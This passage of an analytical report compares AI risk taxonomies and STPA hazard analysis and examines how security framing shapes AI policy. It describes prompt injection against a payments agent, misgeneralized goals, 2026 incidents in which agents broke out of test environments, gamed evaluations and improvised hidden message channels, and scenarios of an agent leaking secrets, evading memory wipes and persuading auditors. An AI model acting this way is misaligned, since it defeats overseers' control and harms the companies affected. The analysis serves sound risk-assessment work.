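A week after announcing that report, NIST released a draft entirely about attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of ML method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents, which now have their own index, and is taking comments until December 18. A misgeneralized goal has no place in this hierarchy because it involves no attacker. That omission is reasonable in a work on adversarial attacks, but it would be a problem if an agency took the taxonomy for a full list of what can go wrong.

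The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, collects risks that other people have written about and sorts each one by three questions about its cause. The first release included 777 risks from 43 documents.

| Question | Shares in the 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | AI 51%, humans 34% |
| Intent: is the outcome intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 37% |
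| Timing: when does it arise? | Before deployment 10%, after deployment 65% |

The remaining risks in each row either fit neither answer or come from documents that don't specify one. The middle row suggests that a catalogue limited to deliberate acts would omit a large part of what people worry about. It doesn't show that accidents do as much harm as attacks, because the repository counts how often documents describe a risk, not how often it happens.

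The repository can hold a misgeneralized goal, but it is awkward to classify by intent. Slattery and colleagues call an outcome intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The CoinRun agent's developers didn't expect it to run past the coin, but that was the expected result of pursuing the agent's own goal, which was to go right. "Unintentional" is the more useful answer, since the developers are the ones who can act on it. A second classification, by subject, avoids the difficulty because it has a category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and the category's description includes goal misgeneralization by name.

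Cisco has the most ambitious aim of the four. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* claims to cover "the full range of AI risks" and gives Cisco's framework a "Yes" on all seven points in its comparison with other frameworks. The framework has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and the report defines the objectives as attackers' goals. Cisco also includes 25 types of harmful content, which it says don't necessarily result from attacks.

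The two parts don't combine well. In the full listing, all 25 content types are subtechniques under one of the 19 objectives, so "Hallucinations / Misinformation" is formally a method an attacker uses to reach a goal, although a model can also invent a fact when a user simply asks for a train time. Cisco's definition of AI safety includes alignment with human values, but most of the safety half is about what a model writes or shows. The hospital's agent books an appointment on the wrong date but produces nothing offensive or false. The list does include Goal Hijacking and Goal Manipulation, but both are things an attacker does to a model.

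The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, starts from an AI's behaviour. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) uses a set of "indicators", behaviours that would be worrying if observed, such as deception, scheming, unauthorized acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralization. Documented evidence of such a behaviour is an "indication", and the evidence determines a warning level from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (people have fundamentally lost the means of control).

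In August 2026, IST used this scheme to rate the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2. An incident reaches that level when the behaviour moves from a test environment into production systems and several indications point to the same indicator. In these incidents, the shared indicator was unauthorized acquisition of resources. A government can use a scale like this to decide when to start worrying, and none of the other schemes is designed for that.

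IST's use of goal misgeneralization is less convincing, though. It reported the indicator in the OpenAI case because the model was "hyperfocused" on its hacking test and combined several attack methods to pass it. But the model had been assigned to pass the test. Extreme persistence at an assigned task may be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that training left the model with a different goal. OpenAI's later account pointed mainly to specification gaming. IST had little to go on because it was writing before that account appeared, but the difficulty would remain with better information. The other indicators are mostly behaviour that an observer can see, while goal misgeneralization is an explanation of behaviour, so identifying it also requires finding out what the model's training rewarded.

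### What one list loses

The table shows the nearest place in each of the seven schemes for three hypothetical problems: a model that somebody poisoned, a model with a misgeneralized goal, and a wrong setting that an operator entered.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Poisoned model | Misgeneralized goal | Operator's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Whether an adversary meant it | Poisoning attack | No entry; falls between reward hacking and distributional shifts | No entry, unless the mistake was poor testing |
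| Bryan and colleagues | Kind of damage, and whether it is unique to agents | Agent compromise | Only as an effect, agent misalignment | Excessive agency, if the agent got too much power |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Who directed the action and whose limits it broke | Not a control incident, if the backdoor was intentional | Control incident only if the agent breaks a limit | Disputed, as in the payroll case |
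| Vassilev and colleagues | Stage of attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Data poisoning | No place | No place unless an attacker uses it |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Entity, intent and timing | Human, intentional, before deployment | AI, probably unintentional | Human, unintentional, usually after deployment |
| Cisco's framework | The attacker's objective | Training Data Poisoning | No entry | Insufficient Access Controls, as an opening for an attacker |
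| IST | Observed behaviour | Visible only through what the model does | An indicator of its own | A condition that made the incident possible |

Only the MIT repository has a reasonably clear place for all three, because it records the cause in separate columns. A list that grouped them by what went wrong would lose the information people need for repairs. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in the software that passes requests to language models, rejects sorting by symptom for this reason. Two of its faults produce error 429, which a server returns when it refuses further requests. Engineers fix one by spreading out the repeated requests that users' software sends, and the other by freeing resources on the server.

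The hospital's booking records could likewise look the same whether someone had tampered with the training letters, the agent had learned the wrong goal from genuine letters, or a clerk had swapped two priority codes. A single heading such as "unfair scheduling" would group all three together, though they need different responses. In the first case, the hospital should find out who had access to the letters, warn other users of the same data, and expect the culprit to try something else. In the second, it needs to retrain the agent on more varied letters. In the third, it can quickly correct the codes, and retraining would waste money.

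Counts also become hard to interpret. If a shared list shows 20 cases of unfair scheduling one year and 30 the next, the extra ten might be the work of one gang, the result of one model that many hospitals bought, or ten unrelated typing errors. A regulator would respond differently to each, but can't tell from the total which one happened.

A list with a separate field for the cause avoids most of this, as long as people can leave the field blank. The cause is often unknown at the start of an investigation, and people will guess if the form requires an answer. Security staff will tend to guess an attacker, because they have trained to find attackers.

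## Would an analysis that starts from hazards do better?

Starting from hazards would probably work better for deciding what an AI system must never do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry, starts from the harm to prevent and leaves causes until last. An analyst can therefore begin without assuming an attacker or ruling one out. But STPA provides little information about what attackers do, and there is still little evidence that it works for AI.

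### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built STPA on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

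Thomas (2024) draws this accident as a control loop. The software is the controller, shutting off the engines is its control action, and the sensor signal is its feedback. The controller uses the feedback to build a process model, an internal picture of the situation. Here the process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground.

"Control" is used here in the systems engineering sense of anything meant to keep a process within limits, such as a command to a valve, a manager's spending rule or a law. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) distinguishes this from "AI control", which means safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model is scheming against them.

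An STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders list the losses they find unacceptable, and the analyst works out which hazards could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They say analysts should describe hazards without naming a cause or a component, because an analyst who writes down one cause at this stage can easily overlook the others. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" therefore qualifies as a hazard, but "brake failure" doesn't.

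The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. It includes people and organizations as well as machines. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that anyone will obey it.

In the third step, the analyst considers how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways:

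- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives the command when it causes a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

They call this list of categories provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a dangerous situation that belongs in one of them.

The analyst looks for causes only in the fourth step, by writing loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe command might go wrong on its way to the process.

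### An agent that approves payments

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and approve them for payment. The company wants to avoid losing money (L-1) and losing suppliers (L-2). The hazards are then that the company pays money it doesn't owe (H-1) or pays a debt late (H-2). "A fraudster deceives the agent" would be a poor entry in the list of hazards because it is a cause.

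Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the company must not pay money it doesn't owe." A further constraint covers failure by requiring that somebody notice a wrong payment in time to recall it.

In the control structure, a finance manager sets the agent's spending limit and can suspend it. The agent sends approvals to the payment software, which instructs the bank. The software reports completed payments back to the agent and the manager. The agent also reads invoices and a delivery record kept by a clerk. The diagram alone shows that the manager has little chance of spotting a wrong payment, because the manager sees what the company has paid but not what it has received.

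The analyst then applies the four categories to the command "approve payment".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a valid invoice unapproved after its due date | H-2 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent approves an invoice for goods that have not arrived | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent approves a payment to a supplier's new bank account before anyone has confirmed the change | H-1 |
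| Wrong duration | The agent's standing approval for a monthly fee continues after the contract ends | H-1 |

Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. In the invoice example, the analyst would write "the agent approves an invoice for goods that have not arrived." This matters for AI because the wording "the agent approves an invoice because it wrongly believes the goods have arrived" would exclude an agent that has the right information and disregards it, as one with a misgeneralized goal might.

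At least three quite different events could lead to this unsafe approval.

| Cause | What happens | What goes wrong in the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in the invoice tells the agent to treat the goods as delivered | An outsider's instruction arrives through a channel meant for information |
| Misgeneralized goal | Training correctly rewarded the agent for approving only delivered goods, but all those invoices had valid order numbers and the others didn't, so it learned to go by the number. A new supplier then sends numbered invoices before shipping | The delivery record is correct, but the agent disregards it |
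| Clerk's mistake | A clerk marks the wrong order as delivered | The agent's process model is wrong because the record is wrong |

The analyst wrote down the unsafe approval before considering any of these causes, and didn't need to decide whether to blame a fraudster, the agent's training or the clerk. The handbook's prompts for the fourth step then lead to all three. They include false information, a flawed decision procedure, and correct information that the controller ignores. They also cover cases where the agent behaves properly, such as when it holds an invoice but a bug makes the payment software pay it anyway.

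The company could now have the payment software check the delivery record itself and refuse to pay for anything that hasn't arrived. This would stop the wrong payment whether it came from prompt injection or the misgeneralized goal, even if nobody had guessed that the agent was going by order numbers. It wouldn't catch the clerk's mistake, because the software would read the same false record, but a scanner at the warehouse door would help with that.

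The company still has to find the cause of a wrong payment because the repair depends on it, as with the hospital's booking records. STPA only postpones that search until the company knows what it has to prevent.

The same steps would help with the hospital's scheduling agent. The analyst would have an obvious unsafe action to list, "The agent books an urgent patient too late", and would have to ask how anyone at the hospital would find out. That leads fairly directly to checking urgent patients' waiting times, whichever doctor wrote the letter. MITRE's assurance process allows such a check but doesn't lead a team to it so directly.

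### Adding the attacker at the end

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Leveson extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. The early steps stay the same, and the analyst considers deliberate acts only when developing the loss scenarios. According to Leveson and Thomas, the analyst then also considers, at each point in the loop, whether an adversary could introduce the flaw, or forge, alter, block or read the information passing through. At the payments company, the analyst would ask whether somebody could forge a delivery record or block the manager's order to suspend the agent.

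The argument for this order is that defenders have more influence over their own system than over who attacks it. A list of unacceptable losses is also much shorter than a list of possible attackers and changes less often. Investigators may never establish intent, and Hugging Face had to protect its systems before anyone knew whose agents were inside them.

But the single extra consideration requires an analyst to know how attackers search for weaknesses, which STPA-Sec doesn't provide. Suppose the delivery check fails for one invoice in 10,000, when the supplier's name contains an unusual character. The company might accept that risk if only honest suppliers sent invoices. A fraudster who discovers the flaw will put that character in every invoice, so the one-in-10,000 rate is no longer a useful measure of the risk.

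Control loops are also poorly suited to analyzing leaks, since a company can lose confidential data even if every command was correct. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) addresses this by examining a system's functions. An analyst asks whether a function could fail, run under improper conditions such as a risk of leaking data, or take too long. The analyst then uses guide words to look for causes in the function itself and in its surroundings, including its inputs and computing resources.

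### What analysts have found at AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secrets. An earlier paper had sketched an argument that this arrangement was safe, and Mylius looked for causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. In one loss scenario, staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent. In another, the agent gets around regular memory wipes by keeping notes in ordinary files. In others, a memory wipe fails without anyone noticing, or the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work.

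Two of these scenarios resemble what happened at OpenAI a year later, when its agents left notes for one another in an internal service and on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. The resemblance is encouraging, but Mylius chose the scenarios to illustrate the method, not to predict events. The comparison with the earlier sketch is also weak evidence for STPA, because nobody intended the sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

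The analysis is also less hazard-based than its title suggests. It takes its 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and the four that Mylius lists all describe something the agent does, such as transmitting sensitive data. The handbook advises against naming a component in a hazard. If an employee carelessly published the same data, the loss would be the same, but none of those four hazards would cover it.

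*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an analysis without a culprit. It models a coding agent inside a generic AI company, based on what real companies have published. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. One of the hazards it lists is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities. Shutting down the agent too late is an unsafe control action that leads to this hazard, and it might happen because an alert arrived late or a decision needed too many approvals. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts is a remedy for that kind of delay.

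Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With STECA, which looks for gaps in an early description of a system, they found that the published frameworks mention the power to pause or restrict an AI without identifying who has it, although they do name someone who can expand its use. With FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine, they identified several ways good safeguards can decay. When a company switches to a new model, for example, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Human reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

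None of this requires an attacker or a broken part, so it would be very hard to enter in ATLAS. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that these problems occur at any company, so their findings are best read as a list of things for companies to check. The two studies show that STPA can produce plausible warnings about AI, but not that it prevents accidents.

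### From hazards to a safety case

The results of an STPA can form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Mylius describes a pattern that starts with a claim such as "this agent is safe to use for approving invoices." That claim is supported by claims that the company has prevented each loss, then each hazard, and so on down to the loss scenarios. The lowest claims are supported by evidence that the safeguards work, such as a test in which the payment software refused every approval for undelivered goods. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the agent seems safe. But the argument covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and a company writing a safety case for its own product has a reason to stop looking for more. Mylius also cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of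 the investigators of the OpenAI incident, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, partly because it is difficult to deal with models that might be scheming.

### Time, judgement and missing cases

The most common complaint about STPA is that it is slow. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students used STPA and two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from each part that could fail. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer.

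Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, report that STPA is much cheaper than traditional methods. Experienced analysts may well be faster, but Leveson invented the method, and an AI company trying it for the first time would be more like the students. The work also grows quickly with the size of the system. Mylius numbers the control actions in his analysis up to at least 24, which makes at least 96 combinations to consider before writing any loss scenarios.

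The best reply is a pilot at Google that Mylius describes. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little work for a company of Google's size, but five months is a long time at a company that may replace its model before the analysis is finished. Much of the diagram, though, covers the people and software around the model and would still apply to the next one.

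Language models could speed up the work, since STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. Carlucci and colleagues had a model suggest loss scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform STPA and finds new hazards in them. A tool might send out a report with unresolved errors, or someone might tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. A company that uses AI to look for hazards therefore also has to protect that AI against attack.

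Results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people working from the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Tests of whether analysts reproduce their own STPA results have found only weak to moderate reliability. STPA did better in McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, where it came closest of four methods to a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may simply have had the best analyst.

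*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal procedure for writing loss scenarios, intended to guide beginners and expose gaps. The procedure should reduce the variation in the last step, although two analysts can still disagree about where the system ends. Ranking the scenarios also takes judgement. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, ranked scenarios partly by the hospital department's own recent experience, so its conclusions can't be extended to other departments.

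ATLAS entries also involve judgement, as the mislabelled prompt injection in the OpenClaw case shows. But anyone can compare that entry with the public definition and report the mistake, whereas an outsider would find it much harder to notice a hazard missing from a company's private STPA.

The most serious practical weakness of STPA for AI seems to be that it has no shared catalogue of observed cases. Two hospitals that bought the same scheduling agent might each do an STPA and never learn what the other had found. Carlucci and colleagues explain that people who estimate the risk of cyberattacks can use ATT&CK to divide an attack into standard steps and draw on decades of data about attackers. There is no comparable framework for loss of control.

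A catalogue is possible in principle, but for now it is mostly a proposal. Leveson's group has a companion method for investigating accidents, CAST, which uses the same kind of diagram and doesn't require an adversary. Published CAST reports could give analysts cases to learn from, and Mylius suggests that AI companies share analyses and standard components.

### Goals that nobody can draw

An engineer analysing an aircraft's brakes can read the rules that the brake controller follows. Nobody wrote the rules of a trained model, so the part of the diagram that should contain them is largely blank. *RL-STPA* (2026) makes the related point, about reinforcement learning, that STPA's steps fit engineered components clearly but analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural networks.

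An analyst can often work around the blank. The payments company could require a separate delivery check without knowing that its agent went by order numbers. Mylius similarly treats the inside of the model as a separate research problem and applies STPA to the system around it. This works when somebody outside the model can check the result, as the warehouse can for deliveries. It works less well for an agent that gives strategic advice, because nobody may know for years whether the advice was good. To find out what such an agent is pursuing, a developer would still need varied tests or a way to read the model's internals.

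Agents can also make the diagram inaccurate by creating new ways to communicate. A control structure drawn from OpenAI's official design would have shown its agents working separately, without the message board they improvised. Mylius's scenario about notes hidden in files suggests that a careful analyst can anticipate improvised channels. But the analyst has to treat every place where an agent can write as a possible channel, and a large company has a great many such places.

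### Where ATLAS is the better tool

In the last step of STPA-Sec, an analyst has to work out how an adversary could make the agent approve a false invoice. STPA-Sec doesn't supply the attack methods, but ATLAS lists many, including different kinds of prompt injection, poisoned training data and changes to an agent's configuration, often with a case showing how somebody used them. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and a red team can start working from this material the same day.

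ATLAS is also more useful when time is short. A small firm that has to secure a chatbot in a few days will probably get more from reading the Realized techniques than from drawing its first control structure.

The two approaches can work together. MITRE's *Threat Modeling With ATT&CK* explains how to add ATT&CK to a method that an organization already uses, such as attack trees, which map the possible routes to an attacker's goal. A team could use ATLAS in the same way within STPA. It would first decide that the payments agent must never pay for undelivered goods, then search the catalogue for ways an attacker could make it do so. The team would already have listed the clerk's mistake and the misgeneralized goal.

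## What changes when AI risk is described in the language of attackers?

A company that finds a threat to its AI system can turn to agencies with the staff, money and legal powers to respond, but it has few places to report a hazard. Describing AI failures in the language of attackers can therefore get them attention quickly. It can also draw attention away from the developer's own decisions and from faults that look nothing like an attack. Two government institutes that dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 offer a rough test of how much is overlooked. Both still publish work on AI that misbehaves without an attacker, but neither has an obvious place for an ordinary fault like the one in the hospital's scheduling agent.

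### Using what agencies already have

Governments run programmes against insider risk, the danger that somebody with legitimate access will do harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that the US definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A clerk who accidentally leaves secret papers on a train is therefore an insider risk. A model that pursues the wrong goal using only the access it should have is also an insider risk in principle, but ATLAS can't record such a case.

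US agencies vet people before giving them access to secrets, keep vetting them afterwards and monitor what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to do the equivalent for AI models by testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and deciding in advance which behaviour would end its access. This already matters because the US military has put models on classified networks and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model, but changing a definition is much easier than setting up a new agency.

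The memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. Copies of a model share the same tendencies, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas an employer who vets one clerk learns little about the next. Much of the memo's evidence of misconduct, such as blackmail and sabotage, comes from tests designed to provoke it, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently in use. These programmes also exist to protect national security, so they would probably not cover late appointments at a hospital.

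Whether a problem is called safety or security can also determine who funds research on it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that work separately. Legal duties can depend on the label too. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Security was neglected in that case, but an agency that asks only about attackers could just as easily neglect accidents.

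ATT&CK spread partly because CISA urged the whole field to use it, and ATLAS has begun to spread similarly. By May 2026, security agencies from several countries had published joint guidance on AI agents. The NSA names its Canadian, British and New Zealand counterparts among the signatories. According to a summary by the blogger jcmunera, the agencies recommend modelling threats with ATLAS and OWASP's material on generative AI.

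Security agencies can also write useful advice about failures that involve no attacker. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions human oversight, testing in varied contexts and a clear order of priority among an agent's instructions. Varied testing exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. But the agencies lack a shared vocabulary for such failures. An agency worried about prompt injection can cite an ATLAS technique by number and everyone will know what it means, but it has nothing comparable to cite for a goal that a model learned by accident.

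Security specialists also tend to ask how a disaster would happen. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. These are fair questions, and anyone used to ATT&CK would ask them one tactic at a time.

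The same habit can make people overconfident. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told readers there was "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that are effectively supercomputers. That need is a serious obstacle, but OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's production systems, so it is hard to rule out entirely that a future model could get into a data centre.

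Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some capability and speed. These measures do not change what the agent learned to do in training.

### What drops out of view

Suppose one company releases a model without safeguards and it harms somebody. Another company follows best practice, but a user gets around its safeguards with an attack and causes the same harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold the first company liable, while in the second case the attack might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They add that the law here is unclear, and that the lack of an agreed standard for defending language models also helps the developer. A company may therefore have a financial reason to describe a failure as an attack, even if its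 own choices made the failure likely. Suppose a patient forged the emergency department's letterhead to jump the hospital's queue. The agent's vendor could blame the forger, even though the same fault in the agent was keeping family doctors' patients waiting.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly objected that people often portray such break-outs as something that happened to the company that built the AI. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), she instead listed three human decisions: reducing the models' safety limits for the test, designing the test environment, and giving the agents a tool that let them reach the internet.

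Siskind studies how hostile states and groups use AI, so a security background doesn't prevent someone from noticing a developer's choices. But all three of her examples are about containment rather than the training that had rewarded cheating. OpenAI didn't describe that training publicly until later that month.

The word "rogue" raises the same problem, because it makes the AI the culprit. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that it lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. They are right that the developer remains responsible. Higgins also claims that AI cannot take independent actions, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues that the agents realized they were out of scope.

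The language also affects whom companies ask for help. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics want to know why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on small organizations like METR and Redwood Research instead of established security firms. A security firm might well have been better at containing the intrusion. But investigators from METR and Redwood worked out that the agents were mostly trying to understand how the test would score them, which a firm that specializes in human intruders might not have looked for.

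A focus on determined attackers can also lead an organization to reject cheap safeguards. Qi and colleagues warn that it may neglect measures that would prevent accidents if a skilled adversary could get around them. They cite image-recognition research in which a defence that attackers had beaten still helped considerably with ordinary disturbances. The hospital, for example, could have its system issue a warning whenever an urgent patient's appointment is more than a week away. This would not stop a forger from jumping the queue, but it would flag many of the family doctors' patients.

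People who focus on AI safety can also neglect security. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. They conclude that risk management has to cover both subjects explicitly, whatever an organization calls its work.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will itself damage national security, because the two interact. For example, a military system built on a commercial model gives adversaries new ways to attack it, and its failures can lead to unlawful targeting even when no adversary is involved. They want to return to traditional safety engineering, in which a society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use.

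Engineers can express such a decision as a safety integrity level. At the lowest level, a system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and at the highest, only 0.001% to 0.01%. If the hospital's agent handled 10,000 urgent letters a year, the lowest level would allow 100 to 1,000 late bookings, and the highest no more than one. A list of attack techniques provides no basis for choosing a level. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that democratic institutions, not AI developers, should make that choice.

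They are also sceptical of much AI safety research. They think work on alignment confuses safety with what a system intends, and relies on speculation about AI autonomy. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that objection, since agents broke into real companies without being instructed to. But their argument for setting an acceptable failure rate doesn't depend on the objection, and applies equally to an agent with a misgeneralized goal.

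Describing AI risk in the language of attackers could also encourage secrecy. Qi and colleagues explain that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that corporate secrecy and military classification will together keep outsiders from checking AI systems at all. If the scheduling agent's vendor treated the agent's fault as a vulnerability, it might keep quiet until it had a fix, while other hospitals went on booking urgent patients too late. The evidence so far is mixed, since ATLAS is public and Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all published fairly detailed accounts of their incidents.

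Later work has mostly refined the distinction between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns misaligned objectives to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but acknowledges that misuse is hard to classify. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* offers a more useful reply to the critics. It analyses 25 statements by US agencies, technical organizations and media, and finds two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. One emphasizes particular adversaries and justifies extraordinary measures, while the other emphasizes risk and favours prevention through ordinary regulation. The sample is small, but the distinction is sound, because insider-risk programmes show that security work can cover people who mean no harm. The drawbacks described in this section come mainly from requiring every risk to have an adversary.

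### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, then technology secretary Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the announcement also introduced a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its examples of serious risk were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve someone who intends harm.

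Critics reacted the same day. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", but accepted that the change might be in name only. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying the government seemed to be pivoting towards national security. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would approve systems too early.

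Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the government had to consider risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and that the institute would be critical to this work. The original announcement hadn't mentioned risks from the models.

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would concentrate more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, whose remit is set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That remit includes evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries'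 AI systems. It doesn't mention the possibility that an American model might go wrong without an attacker's involvement.

| | Before the renaming | Stated remit afterwards | Later work on failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Safety and security, which it defined separately | Serious risks with security implications, including risks from models themselves; not bias or freedom of speech | A report on 19 unsanctioned actions by its own test agents |
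| US center | Understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them | Helping industry, improving security, evaluating demonstrable risks and adversaries' systems | Guidance on control incidents; a research post about agents that cheat in evaluations |

The published work is broader than the new names or the US remit suggest. The UK institute's incident report is especially good evidence because it describes failures in the institute's own tests that involved no attacker. In the US, the October 2026 guidance defined a control incident in a way that excludes attackers. The guidance followed a summer of break-outs from test environments, so those incidents probably did more than the remit to put uninstructed behaviour on the center's agenda. NIST's list of AI news also includes work that fits the remit more closely, such as an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a draft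 on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

Carvao (2025) called the US change a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Position* (2026) links both renamings to the titles of international AI summits, which changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but argues that they share a movement away from checking for catastrophic risks before a model is released.

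Names alone are weak evidence for this. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the US announcement gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, and the planned name still included "Safety". But the published work doesn't refute the broader claim, since voluntary advice on handling incidents doesn't replace checking a model before release. A better test would compare how each institute divided its staff and money before and after the change.

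Control of the US center may also be shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that the commerce secretary had invited the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser to help manage the center. If a cybersecurity official helps set its priorities, the center will probably do more work on attackers, though this is a guess.

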